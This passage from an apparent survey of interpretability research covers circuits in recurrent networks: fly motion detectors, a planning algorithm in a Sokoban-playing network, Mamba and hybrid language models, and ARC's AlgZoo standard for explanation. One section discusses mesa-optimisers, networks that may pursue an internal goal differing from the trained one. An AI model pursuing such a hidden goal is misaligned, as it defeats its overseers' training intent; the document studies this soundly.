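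*FlyHack* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a working circuit may need many connections. It tests whether the most important of 604 connections can detect motion on their own, in models of the fly's visual system that follow its measured wiring. A set of connections passed if, with all the others removed, the model still responded roughly as before to at least six of eight moving patterns. Sets chosen by the actual effect of removing each connection needed a median of 320 connections to pass. A search that built up sets step by step found no passing set of 60 or fewer connections in any of ten models.

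The task looked much easier when the researchers replaced the other connections' signals with their averages for the same stimulus instead of with zero. The search found sets that passed in 16 of 20 cases, and these sets had a median of 4.5 connections. But only three of them contained a path from the fly's light receptors to the units from which the researchers read the direction of motion. In the other 13, the stimulus could not have reached the output through the connections in the set, so the information came from the averages.

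## A planning algorithm in a recurrent convolutional network that plays Sokoban

A recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban is harder to interpret than small networks trained on designed tasks. It has 1.29 million parameters, combines convolution with recurrence, and learned to play by trial and error. Its hidden state has the same layout as the game board. This has helped researchers read from it moves that the network will make up to 50 steps later, and explain part of how the weights compute those moves.

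### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares on a grid. The player cannot pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels discussed here are 10 by 10 squares, including a border of walls, and contain four boxes and four targets.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network's design, the deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). DRC(3,3) has a stack of three ConvLSTM layers and runs it three times, called ticks, before every move. The weights are the same at every tick, and the top layer's output at one tick is an input to the bottom layer at the next. Each layer's hidden state has 32 channels, 96 in total, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. After the third tick, a small fully connected network converts the top layer's hidden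 state into a move.

Guez and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The training was model-free, meaning the network had no separate component for predicting how a move would change the board and no built-in search procedure. It still solved 99 per cent of new levels from the easiest set, compared with 96 per cent for a large residual network and 74 per cent for an LSTM without convolutions.

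The researchers' most suggestive evidence of planning was that the network did better when it had extra time before its first move. They kept the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that the network processed the same board several more times. It then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. An LSTM without convolutions did not improve.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained and released a new DRC(3,3). Six thinking steps raised its solve rate on medium levels from 76.6 to 81.3 per cent. In the levels that it solved only with these extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early when it ran without them.

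The network also gains computation time by walking in a circle before it touches a box. Forcing the network to take six thinking steps eliminated about 75 per cent of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the network followed its original route for at least 30 more moves in at least 60 per cent of levels. The circles therefore seem to help by allowing extra computation, but these experiments don't show what the network computes.

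### Plans that a probe can read

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC(3,3) and looked for plans in its cell state. They used linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each prediction was up, down, left, right or never. Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, and including the neighbouring squares helped little. Information about what will happen on a square is therefore mostly stored at that square.

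Together, the probes' predictions for all squares form a map of arrows. Bush and colleagues tracked how this map changed from tick to tick. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and some changed after running into an obstacle. When the researchers kept the player still for five steps, the probes' predictions improved over the 15 extra ticks.

To test whether the network uses these maps, they built 400 levels with a short route and a long one, 200 for the player's path and 200 for a box's path. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the cell state along the short route, and its vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. With edits to the third layer, the network solved the level by the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases for the player's path and 80.6 per cent for a box's path. With random vectors of similar size,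 the rates were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent.

Those levels were simple and made for the purpose. In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on ordinary hard levels. Changing the predicted direction of a box on one square changed its actual direction as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases, compared with only 7.1 per cent for the player's direction. Edits that would have left a box stuck often failed, so the researchers also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked. At least one did in 82.5 per cent of cases for boxes and 20.7 per cent for the player.

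### Channels that mark future moves

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the same network represents future moves much more simply. They inspected all 96 channels and found that many mark these moves directly, so researchers can read them without a probe. For example, a box-right channel is active on the squares from which the player will push a box to the right. Some channels mark moves with negative values, and many are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, which the researchers corrected for.

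| Group | Channels | What they mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Future pushes in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The player's future moves in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action, local | 4 | The next move, at the player's square |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | The next move, across the whole board |
| Entity | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
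| No label | 21 | Unclear |

Taufeeque and colleagues call the first three groups path channels. Short-term path channels mark moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term ones mark moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The distinction is useful when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the later push until the earlier one is over, and the later push then passes into a short-term channel.

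The researchers tested whether the 59 path channels carry the plan from one move to the next by erasing what chosen channels had stored from the previous step. The network could still recompute those channels from the board and the channels left intact.

| Channels erased | Fall in solve rate on medium levels |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The other 37 channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

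The last row shows that the number of channels alone does not explain the difference between the first two rows. The 37 other channels include those for the next action, which the network needs in order to move. Erasing them does little harm here, presumably because the network recomputes the next action at every step. The experiment therefore shows where the network stores its plan, but not which channels matter most overall.

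The network also carries its plan mainly in the hidden state, whereas a language LSTM keeps grammatical number in its cell state. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of every move lowered the solve rate by 21 per cent. Doing the same to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level.

Taufeeque and colleagues then edited the channels to make the network choose a different move. They again counted an edit as successful if any alternative direction worked, so the results should be compared with the probes' best-case figures.

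| What the researchers edited | Box moves | Agent moves |
|---|---|---|
| Movement channels | 86.3% | 53.2% |
| Directions found by probes | 82.5% | 20.7% |

The gap for box moves is weak evidence that the channels work better than the probes, because it is only 3.8 points, the two figures have margins of error of 2.1 and 2.5 points, and the two experiments used different sets of positions. The gap for agent moves is too large to dismiss for these reasons. The researchers' explanation is that the probes also put weight on channels that correlate with the plan without affecting it. Even the agent-movement channels score only 53.2 per cent, because they affect the next move only when the player is not pushing a box. Edits to the next-action channels worked about 99 per cent of the time.

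### Building a path on a small level

A room of 4 by 4 squares, surrounded by walls, is enough to trace the main steps of the algorithm by hand. The box starts on square a.

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| floor | floor | floor | floor |
| floor | a (box) | b | c |
| floor | d | wall | e |
| floor | f | g | target |

The player can push the box right twice and then down twice, through b, c and e, or down twice and then right twice, through d, f and g. The free squares along the top and the left let the player get behind the box.

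The first marks come from the convolutional layers that process the image of the board. These layers have no nonlinearity between them, so multiplying their weights together gives their exact combined effect, unlike the similar shortcut in InceptionV1. The combined kernels mark pushes away from a box and pushes that end on a target. In the small level, they mark right and down on a, down on e, and right on g.

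Other kernels then extend these marks. An idealised pair for the box-right channel is

$$K_{\text{forward}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad K_{\text{backward}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The forward kernel marks a square if the square to its left has a mark, because a push to the right brings the box there. The backward kernel marks a square if the square to its right has a mark. Together they extend a path in both directions, one square per convolution. Turn kernels do the same between channels, so that a push right on b supports a push down on c, and vice versa. Turn kernels are weaker than the forward and backward kernels, so paths tend to continue straight until something blocks them.

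| Stage | Route through c | Route through f |
|---|---|---|
| First marks | right on a, down on e | down on a, right on g |
| After one extension | also right on b, down on c | also down on d, right on f |

Both routes are now complete. The kernels alone would extend some marks too far, for example from right on g to right on the target, or from right on b to right on c, where a wall blocks the push. Negative contributions from the image and the entity channels cancel such marks at targets and obstacles.

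Square a still has marks for two different directions. In the network, short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another on the same square, while each supports itself. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. A simple version, with invented weights and with values limited to the range from 0 to 1, is

$$d_{\text{new}} = 2d - r \qquad\qquad r_{\text{new}} = 2r - d$$

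where $d$ is the mark for down and $r$ the mark for right. If $d = 0.60$ and $r = 0.55$, the next values are 0.65 and 0.50, then 0.80 and 0.35, then 1 and 0. The gap triples each time until one direction has won. The rest of the route through c then loses its support from the box and weakens.

The researchers tested this step on a level with two equally good routes. Normally the slightly stronger route took over within two moves, but after they set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

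Suppose g is a wall, so the route through f is a dead end. The box-right channel then has a negative value at g. The same backward kernels that built the path also prune it by carrying this negative value back along it, which weakens right on f, then down on d, then down on a. If the mark for down on a falls from 0.60 to 0.50, it drops below the 0.55 for right, and the network switches to the route through c.

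To test the pruning mechanism, Taufeeque and colleagues collected cases from 512 levels in which a mark had faded abruptly after a neighbouring square turned negative. When they made the negative value positive, the mark no longer faded in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. They suggest the short-term figure is lower because those channels also turn negative for other reasons, such as losing the competition between directions.

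Finally, the network turns the box's path into moves for the player. To push the box down from a, the player must stand on the square above it and move down. A kernel therefore copies each box-down mark into an agent-down channel, one square higher. The agent-movement channels have their own extension kernels, which find a path from the player to the box. The local next-action channels pick out the move at the player's current square, and the pooled next-action channels spread it across the board, where the final layers read it. Once the box has moved to d, the image of the new board cancels the old mark on a.

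The clear pictures of forward and backward extension are averages over many kernels. Some individual kernels match the ideal matrices above, but most are shifted or have an extra square or two. An average could show a clear pattern even if the network used the individual kernels differently, so the interventions on pruning and selection are important evidence.

### Longer paths and other training runs

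A path that grows by one square per convolution needs either many layers or repeated updates. The 2024 study found that probes could also read plans from a residual network without recurrence. That network built its plans up through its early and middle layers and had to start again at every move, whereas a recurrent network can continue from where it stopped. Consistent with this, *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) found that Sokoban networks that carry their state between moves did best with two to four layers, while those that don't benefited from more depth.

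Growing a path in small steps also limits how far it can reach. If each extension kept 90 per cent of a mark's strength, only about 21 per cent would remain after 15 squares. On boards much larger than those in training, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the marks fade in this way after 10 to 15 squares. The original network solved zigzag levels of up to 15 by 15 squares but none larger, however much thinking time it had. (To run it on large boards at all, the researchers had to replace its final layers, which accept only one board size, with a simple probe for the next action.)

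To counter the fading, the researchers scaled up the kernels that update the hidden state, and the network then solved a level of 40 by 40 squares, 16 times the area of its training boards. The study's main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but the detailed account in its appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop on that level at 1.4. If the signal keeps 90 per cent of its strength from one square to the next, as in the invented example, a factor of 1.2 would turn the 10 per cent loss per square into an 8 per cent gain, and a factor of 1.4 would turn it into a 26 per cent gain. Gains that large could also stop wrong paths from fading, which fits the observation that the network could no longer backtrack.

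The success on the large level supports the general account, because the researchers used the mechanism to predict which kind of change would help. It is weaker evidence for the account's claims about particular kernels, because scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than scaling all the kernels that update the hidden state. The improvement may therefore depend partly on channels that the account doesn't cover.

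The researchers also examined four more DRC(3,3) networks with different random starting weights. An automatic method labelled each channel by how well it predicted future moves, and found between 28 and 36 box- and agent-movement channels in each network. All four networks had similar forward and backward extension kernels, and most clearly showed the winner-takes-all pattern of self-support and mutual inhibition. The algorithm therefore doesn't seem to be specific to one training run. But this comparison covers only labels and average kernels, and the automatic labels matched the manual ones on the original network with an F1 score of only 73.7 per cent.

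### Whether the network is a learned optimiser

Researchers in AI safety use the term mesa-optimiser for a network that has learned to pursue an internal goal by its own search or reasoning. That goal could differ from the one that training rewarded. An earlier post on the same project, *Pacing Outside the Box*, described the Sokoban network as a mesa-optimiser. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their analysis settles whether such networks exist, because they identified both a planning process and a learned value function.

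The paper describes the marks as a value function, meaning that the strength of a mark acts as a score for making that push on that square. Targets raise the scores along a path, obstacles lower them, and the winner-takes-all mechanism picks the highest. The scores also seem to differ from the training reward. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1 points in training, so a longer path should score lower, but the strength of the marks does not depend on path length.

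They demonstrated this on a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. When they started the network with both routes two squares short of the target, it chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network normally chooses short paths because they connect first.

This is good evidence about how the network chooses, but choosing this way doesn't require a value function. Breadth-first search, which explores all routes one step at a time, also finds the shortest path without scoring any route. In the experiment, the longer route won because straight extension kernels are stronger than turn kernels, which looks more like a side effect of the weights than a preference for certain outcomes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had looked for a separate value for each plan and found none. They concluded, with low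 confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value.

The later findings change that picture by showing that the network builds competing partial paths at the same time, drops those that fail and keeps the strongest, so "search" is a fair description. The network also contains part of a model of the game, since the extension kernels encode where a push will move a box. Whether this makes it an optimiser in the sense that matters for safety depends on how flexible its goals are. The post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, about a project that led to the Sokoban work, calls a maze-solving network technically a learned optimiser because it can connect any two points. It adds that the network's range of goals is too limited to teach much about more capable systems. The Sokoban network handles a richer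 task, but everything known about its planning concerns moving boxes to targets.

The account also leaves 21 of the 96 channels unlabeled, though they seem to carry some information about the plan. Their activity correlated on average at 0.40 with a linear combination of the board's current contents and future moves, compared with 0.16 for a combination of the current contents alone. Taufeeque and colleagues also cannot explain how the network switches between boxes, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan. Much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from boxes getting in one another's way, so the unexplained part of the algorithm may include some of the most sophisticated planning.

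### Maze solvers that fail when the mazes change

A network that solves larger problems when given more computation has not necessarily learned a general algorithm. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Rabeendran and colleagues, 2026) tested a recurrent convolutional network that earlier researchers had trained on mazes of 9 by 9 squares. With 3,000 iterations, the network solved every test maze up to 99 by 99.

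None of its training mazes contained loops, and all of them started at a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues allowed the start to have several open neighbours, accuracy on mazes of the original size fell from 100 to 72 per cent. Accuracy also fell rapidly as they added loops, and running the network for longer did not help.

When the network failed on mazes with loops, its answers included the loops. Dead-end filling, a simple maze algorithm, makes the same error. It repeatedly blocks any square with only one open neighbour, except the start and the end, which leaves only the solution and any loops. Across 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, the network's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8 per cent of the time, including the errors.

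But dead-end filling works wherever the start is, so it cannot explain the failures on mazes with an open start. Knutson and colleagues found no pattern in these failures, except that they were more common when the start had more open neighbours. High agreement with a known algorithm on one large set of inputs had hidden a difference that appeared after a small change to the mazes.

As a remedy, Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on small mazes with some loops. Even a few loops greatly improved overall accuracy, but the networks became worse at solving larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer match their behaviour to any algorithm. On most mazes, the original network ended up alternating between two hidden states while its answer stayed correct. This undermines a common explanation of its success, that its hidden state converges to a fixed point representing the solution.

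DRC(3,3) has handled some changes of this kind better. Guez and colleagues found that its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent when levels had seven boxes instead of four. Bush and colleagues give examples of it adapting its plan when walls appeared or disappeared during play. The explanation of its planning also rests on weights and interventions, whereas the case for dead-end filling in the maze solver rests mainly on matching outputs. This difference matters when the networks fail. Fading marks explain why the Sokoban network cannot finish a long zigzag, and this explanation led to a change that extended its reach from 15 by 15 squares to 25 by 25. Nobody has yet found a comparable explanation for the maze solver's trouble with open starts.

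## Whether circuit methods carry over to Mamba and other recurrent language models

The networks in the previous sections are small, and most work on circuits in large language models concerns transformers, which have no recurrent state. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether circuit methods also work on Mamba, a recurrent architecture that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. Mamba performs about as well as transformers of similar size.

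A transformer moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words) by attention. An attention layer stores a key and a value for every earlier token. It compares the current token's query with all the keys and returns an average of the values, weighted towards those whose keys match best. The number of stored keys and values grows with the length of the text, whereas Mamba keeps information about earlier tokens in a state of fixed size.

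### The Mamba layer

A Mamba layer adds its output to its input, as a residual block does. From the input for token $t$, it computes two wider vectors. The first goes through a short convolution, which mixes each entry with the same entry for the last few tokens, and then through a smooth nonlinearity called SiLU. Each entry $x_t$ of the result updates a small state vector $h_t$ of its own:

$$h_t = a_t \odot h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t \qquad\qquad y_t = C_t \cdot h_t + D x_t$$

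The layer computes the step size $\Delta_t$ and the vectors $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current token's entries, so the update depends on the input. The decay is $a_t = e^{-\Delta_t \alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a vector of learned positive numbers. The second wide vector passes through its own SiLU and then multiplies the results $y_t$ as a gate. An output matrix brings the product back to the original width.

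With $\alpha = 1$, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90 per cent of the old state and adds new content at a tenth of its strength. A step size of 3 keeps 5 per cent and adds new content at three times its strength. The step size therefore acts as both the forget gate and the input gate in an LSTM. Unlike those gates, it doesn't depend on the layer's previous state, so the update is linear in $h_{t-1}$.

When unrolled, the update resembles attention. Each earlier token stores a value under the key $B_s$, and the current token retrieves values with the query $C_t$. Suppose one token stores 5 under the key (1, 0), the state decays by a factor of 0.8, and the next token stores 3 under the key (0, 1). The state is then (4, 3). The query (1, 0) retrieves 4 and the query (0, 1) retrieves 3. A third key would have to overlap with the first two, so retrieving its value would also retrieve part of theirs.

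Information can thus pass between tokens in two ways: over a few positions through the convolution, and over any distance through the state.

### Completing a sentence with the right name

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied sentences such as "Ann, Ben and Carl went to the shop. Carl and Ann gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Ben", the only name that isn't repeated. Their Mamba model had 370 million parameters and 48 layers, and it completed about 96 per cent of such sentences correctly.

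Replacing a layer's input with activations from a sentence with a different name had the largest effects in layers 0 and 39. To find out which layers move information between tokens, the researchers fed activations from the altered sentence into every layer's convolution, which also corrupts the states. They then restored the layers one at a time until accuracy reached about 90 per cent. Layers 15 and 39 were always among those restored, but layer 0 was restored in only 18 per cent of cases. Layer 0 therefore seems mostly to process each token separately.

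In layer 39, the convolution shifts each name forward one position, so the name enters the state at the next token. The state carries the names to the end of the sentence, where the layer passes on the information that determines the answer. To test how the state's input represents names, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso subtracted the average activation for one name and added the average for another. This made the model favour the new name more than 95 per cent of the time. The averages were interchangeable among the first three name positions but much less so with the last two, so the network represents a repeated name differently.

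Layer 39 cannot detect the repetition through its convolution, which in practice reaches back only two tokens. An earlier layer, possibly layer 15, must detect it. The study did not establish how that layer does this or how later layers decode the answer. The partial circuit shows where the names go but not how the network identifies the one that occurs only once, which is the main difficulty of the task.

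### Repeating an earlier pattern

In induction, a simpler task, a language model that has read "Marie Curie" should predict "Curie" when it reads "Marie" again. In transformers, one attention head copies information about "Marie" to the position of "Curie". At the second "Marie", another head uses this information to find that position and retrieve "Curie".

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, looked for the equivalent in a 24-layer Mamba with 130 million parameters. They used path patching, a form of activation patching in which a change can spread only along chosen connections. Changing layer 17's state just before the second "Marie" reduced the score for "Curie" most, and changing layer 20's had a weaker effect. Working backwards, they found that the key information enters layer 17's state at the token after "Curie", where the convolution combines "Marie" with "Curie".

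Both architectures therefore store the pair together and use its first word to look up the second. Mamba stores the pair one token later than it needs to, as it does with names in the other circuit. Neither study could explain the delay. The patches show more clearly how the pair enters the state than how the second "Marie" retrieves it.

### Recalling facts

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared a Mamba model with a Pythia transformer, each with 2.8 billion parameters. In one prompt, about which sport Michael Jordan played professionally, they replaced his name with Pelé's. They then restored one activation at a time from the original run and measured how much of the probability of "basketball" came back.

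Across 400 facts, the two places that mattered in both Mamba and the transformer were the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers and the last token of the prompt in the later layers. In transformers, the feedforward layers, which process each token separately, matter mainly at the early site, and attention matters at the late site. The output of Mamba's state also matters at the late site, but no Mamba component has a strong effect at the early site alone. Mamba therefore separates looking up a fact from moving it to the end of the prompt less cleanly than transformers do.

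Sharma and colleagues could still edit facts with a small change to a single weight matrix. All three matrices they tried worked in a range of early and middle layers, and the output matrix worked best.

Another transformer method, blocking attention from one chosen token to another, carried over only in part. Mamba's convolution, nonlinearity and state mix the tokens' contributions, so the researchers could only block a token's influence on all later tokens at once. This gave a similar overall picture of how facts move through the model, but it could not isolate the role of the last token.

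### Steering and bottlenecks

Some interpretability methods don't require finding a circuit. According to Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, Paulo and colleagues showed in 2024 that three of these also work on Mamba: contrastive activation addition, which steers a model by adding a direction to its activations; the tuned lens, which reads a prediction from an intermediate layer; and probes for knowledge that a model doesn't express.

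Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, tried to use interpretability to improve state-space models, the family that includes Mamba. Their analysis of the weights of a Mamba with 130 million parameters suggested that information has to pass through a few components at layer 20. They multiplied selected activations there by 2 or 5. Applying the same procedure to seven models improved performance on six benchmarks by an average of 8.27 per cent, without tuning for each task.

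The evidence for a bottleneck is weaker than the evidence for the gain. The test for important subspaces selected 668 out of 768, too many to suggest a bottleneck. In a comparison of layers, steering layer 20 left accuracy on an instruction-following benchmark at the baseline of 72.5 per cent, while steering nearby layers lowered it. That suggests layer 20 tolerates amplification, not that it was limiting the model. The unchanged accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the 17.5 per cent improvement that the paper reports on the same benchmark. Mohan and colleagues also trained a redesigned Mamba that did better on long texts, but they made several changes at once and did not test them separately.

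### Several sets of heads with the same effect

Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, groups the entries of $x_t$ into heads, and all entries in a head share one step size. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied heads whose step size is unusually large at boundaries, such as a line break or the marker that opens a text. They selected one set of heads for responding specifically to the opening marker and another for high activation alone. In the model with 2.7 billion parameters, the two sets shared only 13 of 254 heads.

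The table shows how much more the model's loss rose when they silenced each set than when they silenced random heads. When the loss rises by 1 nat, the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

| Heads silenced | Loss just after the opening marker | Loss when predicting line breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Marker-specific set | +1.70 | +6.79 |
| High-activation set | +2.40 | +7.34 |
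| Marker-specific set without shared heads | +0.82 | +6.58 |
| High-activation set without shared heads | −0.16 | +1.68 |

Two sets of heads with no overlap both matter for line breaks, so neither set is unique. The signal that led the researchers to these heads also accounts for little of their effect. Altering the part of the step size that depends on the input changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the heads' outputs changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The step size as a whole could still matter, because the intervention left its learned constant part in place.

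Jiang and Zhang found a closer match between the selection of channels and the effect of silencing them in the original Mamba, where each channel has its own step size. Even there, the model failed to retrieve a fact hidden in a long text both when they silenced the selected channels and when they silenced other channels with similar activity.

### Models that combine recurrence with attention

Many recent language models are hybrids, with some attention layers and many recurrent ones. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports that in the hybrid Qwen3.5 family, attention contributes more to answering retrieval questions and the recurrent layers contribute more to general language modelling. Other studies from 2026 show that the recurrent layers also take part in retrieval.

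In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrid models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, recurrent layers 16 to 18 identify the key in question, and attention layer 19 uses their output to form its query. When they copied these layers' states from a prompt about another key, the model answered for that key instead in 99 per cent of cases. Removing the three layers' recurrent output left accuracy at 100 per cent, because later attention layers compensated.

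It is less clear whether the recurrent state can also supply the answer. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave two hybrid models a text, then kept either only attention's stored keys and values or only the recurrent state. With only the recurrent state, the models could not retrieve any values. They still mostly answered in the language the text had requested, which they almost never did with only the keys and values. When the researchers combined the keys and values from one text with the recurrent state from another, the answer took its value from one text and its language from the other at least 99 per cent of the time. They conclude that the recurrent state is not a memory in which the model can look things up.

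Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, found evidence that it can be. Their prompts stated, for example, that a ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, then asked where the ball is. Attention was mostly responsible for turning "Alice" into "garden". But when the researchers swapped Alice's and Bob's locations in the states of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer, the odds shifted towards Bob's location in four of seven hybrids, by factors of 1.3 to 2.7. Further tests in two of them showed that the effect depended on the name, not on the fact's position in the list.

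The two results are compatible if the lookup is real but weak. Kale and colleagues measured changes in odds, and the exchange usually didn't change which answer ranked first. Afendulev and colleagues counted only complete answers, in different models, so they could have missed an effect of this size. Architecture doesn't determine which hybrids do this lookup, since one model showed the effect but the larger model it was derived from did not.

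### How similar the mechanisms are

These studies support the idea that different architectures converge on similar mechanisms, but they compare different things. Wang and colleagues compared features by training sparse autoencoders on Mamba and on a small Pythia, then finding the Mamba feature whose activity correlated best with each Pythia feature over a million tokens. The average best correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models with different random starting weights and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia. They report that repeating the comparison with RWKV, another recurrent language model, supported their conclusions.

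Changing the architecture therefore seems to matter little more than changing the starting weights. However, the comparison slightly favours Mamba, because its 24 layers provided twice as many candidate features as Pythia's 12. The closest matches were also mostly simple features, such as those active on a single word or punctuation mark, and both models were trained on the same text. Two networks with correlated features represent similar things but may compute them differently.

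The comparisons of circuits are less exact. Wang and colleagues judged how similar the induction circuits are by their layout, and acknowledge that they did not measure the similarity. For factual recall, the shared locations may reflect the task more than the mechanism. Sharma and colleagues point out that any model reading from left to right cannot recognise a subject before its last token, so different mechanisms could well operate at the same place.

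Zeng and colleagues ran a stricter test by exchanging parts between hybrid models from two families, Qwen3.5 and Granite, which use different recurrent updates. They replaced the recurrent layers that prepare the query in one model with those from another, using fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' activations. They did not change either model's weights.

| Source of the layers | Model receiving them | Accuracy with layers removed | With the new layers' recurrence switched off | With the new layers intact |
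|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite-1B | 1% | 28% | 92% |
| Granite-1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30% | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Granite-7B | 0% | 18% | 94% |
| Granite-7B | Qwen3.5-9B | 35% | 21% | 46% |

The third column of figures is good evidence of a shared function, because the linear maps achieved little without the recurrence. The exception is the last row, where the receiving model scored 75 per cent with its own layers. The two groups of recurrent layers that the researchers transferred normally have an attention layer between them in Granite-7B, which may be why the two groups worked less well together. The test compares hybrids with each other, on one artificial task, so it doesn't show that a purely recurrent model and a transformer share a circuit.

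The contents of the recurrent state remain the least understood part of these models. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso plotted how the step size adds and removes information in layer 39 but learned little from it. Afendulev and colleagues found that, with the recurrent state alone, models given a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight" often misidentified "sunlight" as a word from the list, but rarely did so when only one of its parts had appeared. These errors suggest that the state preserved the parts of the words but not which parts belonged together. Yet the hybrids that Kale and colleagues studied preserved information about who was where, and nobody has explained how a state of fixed size preserves some combinations and loses others.

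## What a complete explanation of a small network requires

Researchers have failed to fully explain even a recurrent network with 432 parameters, and nobody expects a complete explanation of a Mamba model with billions soon. Part of the problem is that researchers don't agree on what a complete explanation is. Rangamani, for example, described the account of modular addition as complete although it leaves out how the units multiply. A loose standard is risky because, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

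In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a stricter, numerical standard and a set of networks to try it on, called *AlgZoo*. These recurrent networks and transformers learned simple algorithmic tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32.

### Explanation as an estimate

For ARC, explaining a network means estimating how well it performs by deduction from its weights, without running it on examples. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate. Someone who knows only that a network has to choose between ten positions could estimate its accuracy at 10 per cent. That is also a mechanistic estimate, but a very crude one, so ARC judges estimates by two criteria.

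One yardstick compares the estimate with random sampling, the usual way to measure accuracy. If the true accuracy is $p$, testing the network on $N$ random inputs gives a mean squared error of

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

Estimating an accuracy of 95.3 per cent by sampling 1,000 inputs gives a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate passes if it is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. Since one estimate can be right by luck, ARC averages the error over many networks, such as copies of one network with noise added to the weights. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always match sampling, given suitable hints about the network.

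The stricter standard is surprise accounting. An event with a probability of $1/2^k$ carries $k$ bits of surprise. The total surprise is the surprise of any favourable facts the explanation relies on, plus whatever surprise remains in the network's accuracy once one knows the explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. Training selects unusual weights, so an explanation may rely on some coincidences, but only as many as training can account for. A list of 1,000 correct answers, each with an even chance of being right, would do badly by this measure because it would contain 1,000 bits of surprise.

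Neither yardstick requires an explanation to be unique, which is convenient because a network can have many faithful circuits.

### Two neurons

The AlgZoo networks that ARC has studied longest read a sequence of $n$ numbers and give the position of the second largest. They are plain recurrent networks without biases:

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + U x_t) \qquad\qquad \text{scores} = V h_n$$

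The hidden state starts at zero, and the position with the highest score is the answer. The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has two neurons and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It has 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 weights. ARC also built a version by hand:

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

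| Input | State after the first number | Second step before ReLU | Final state | Scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | first |
| (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | second |

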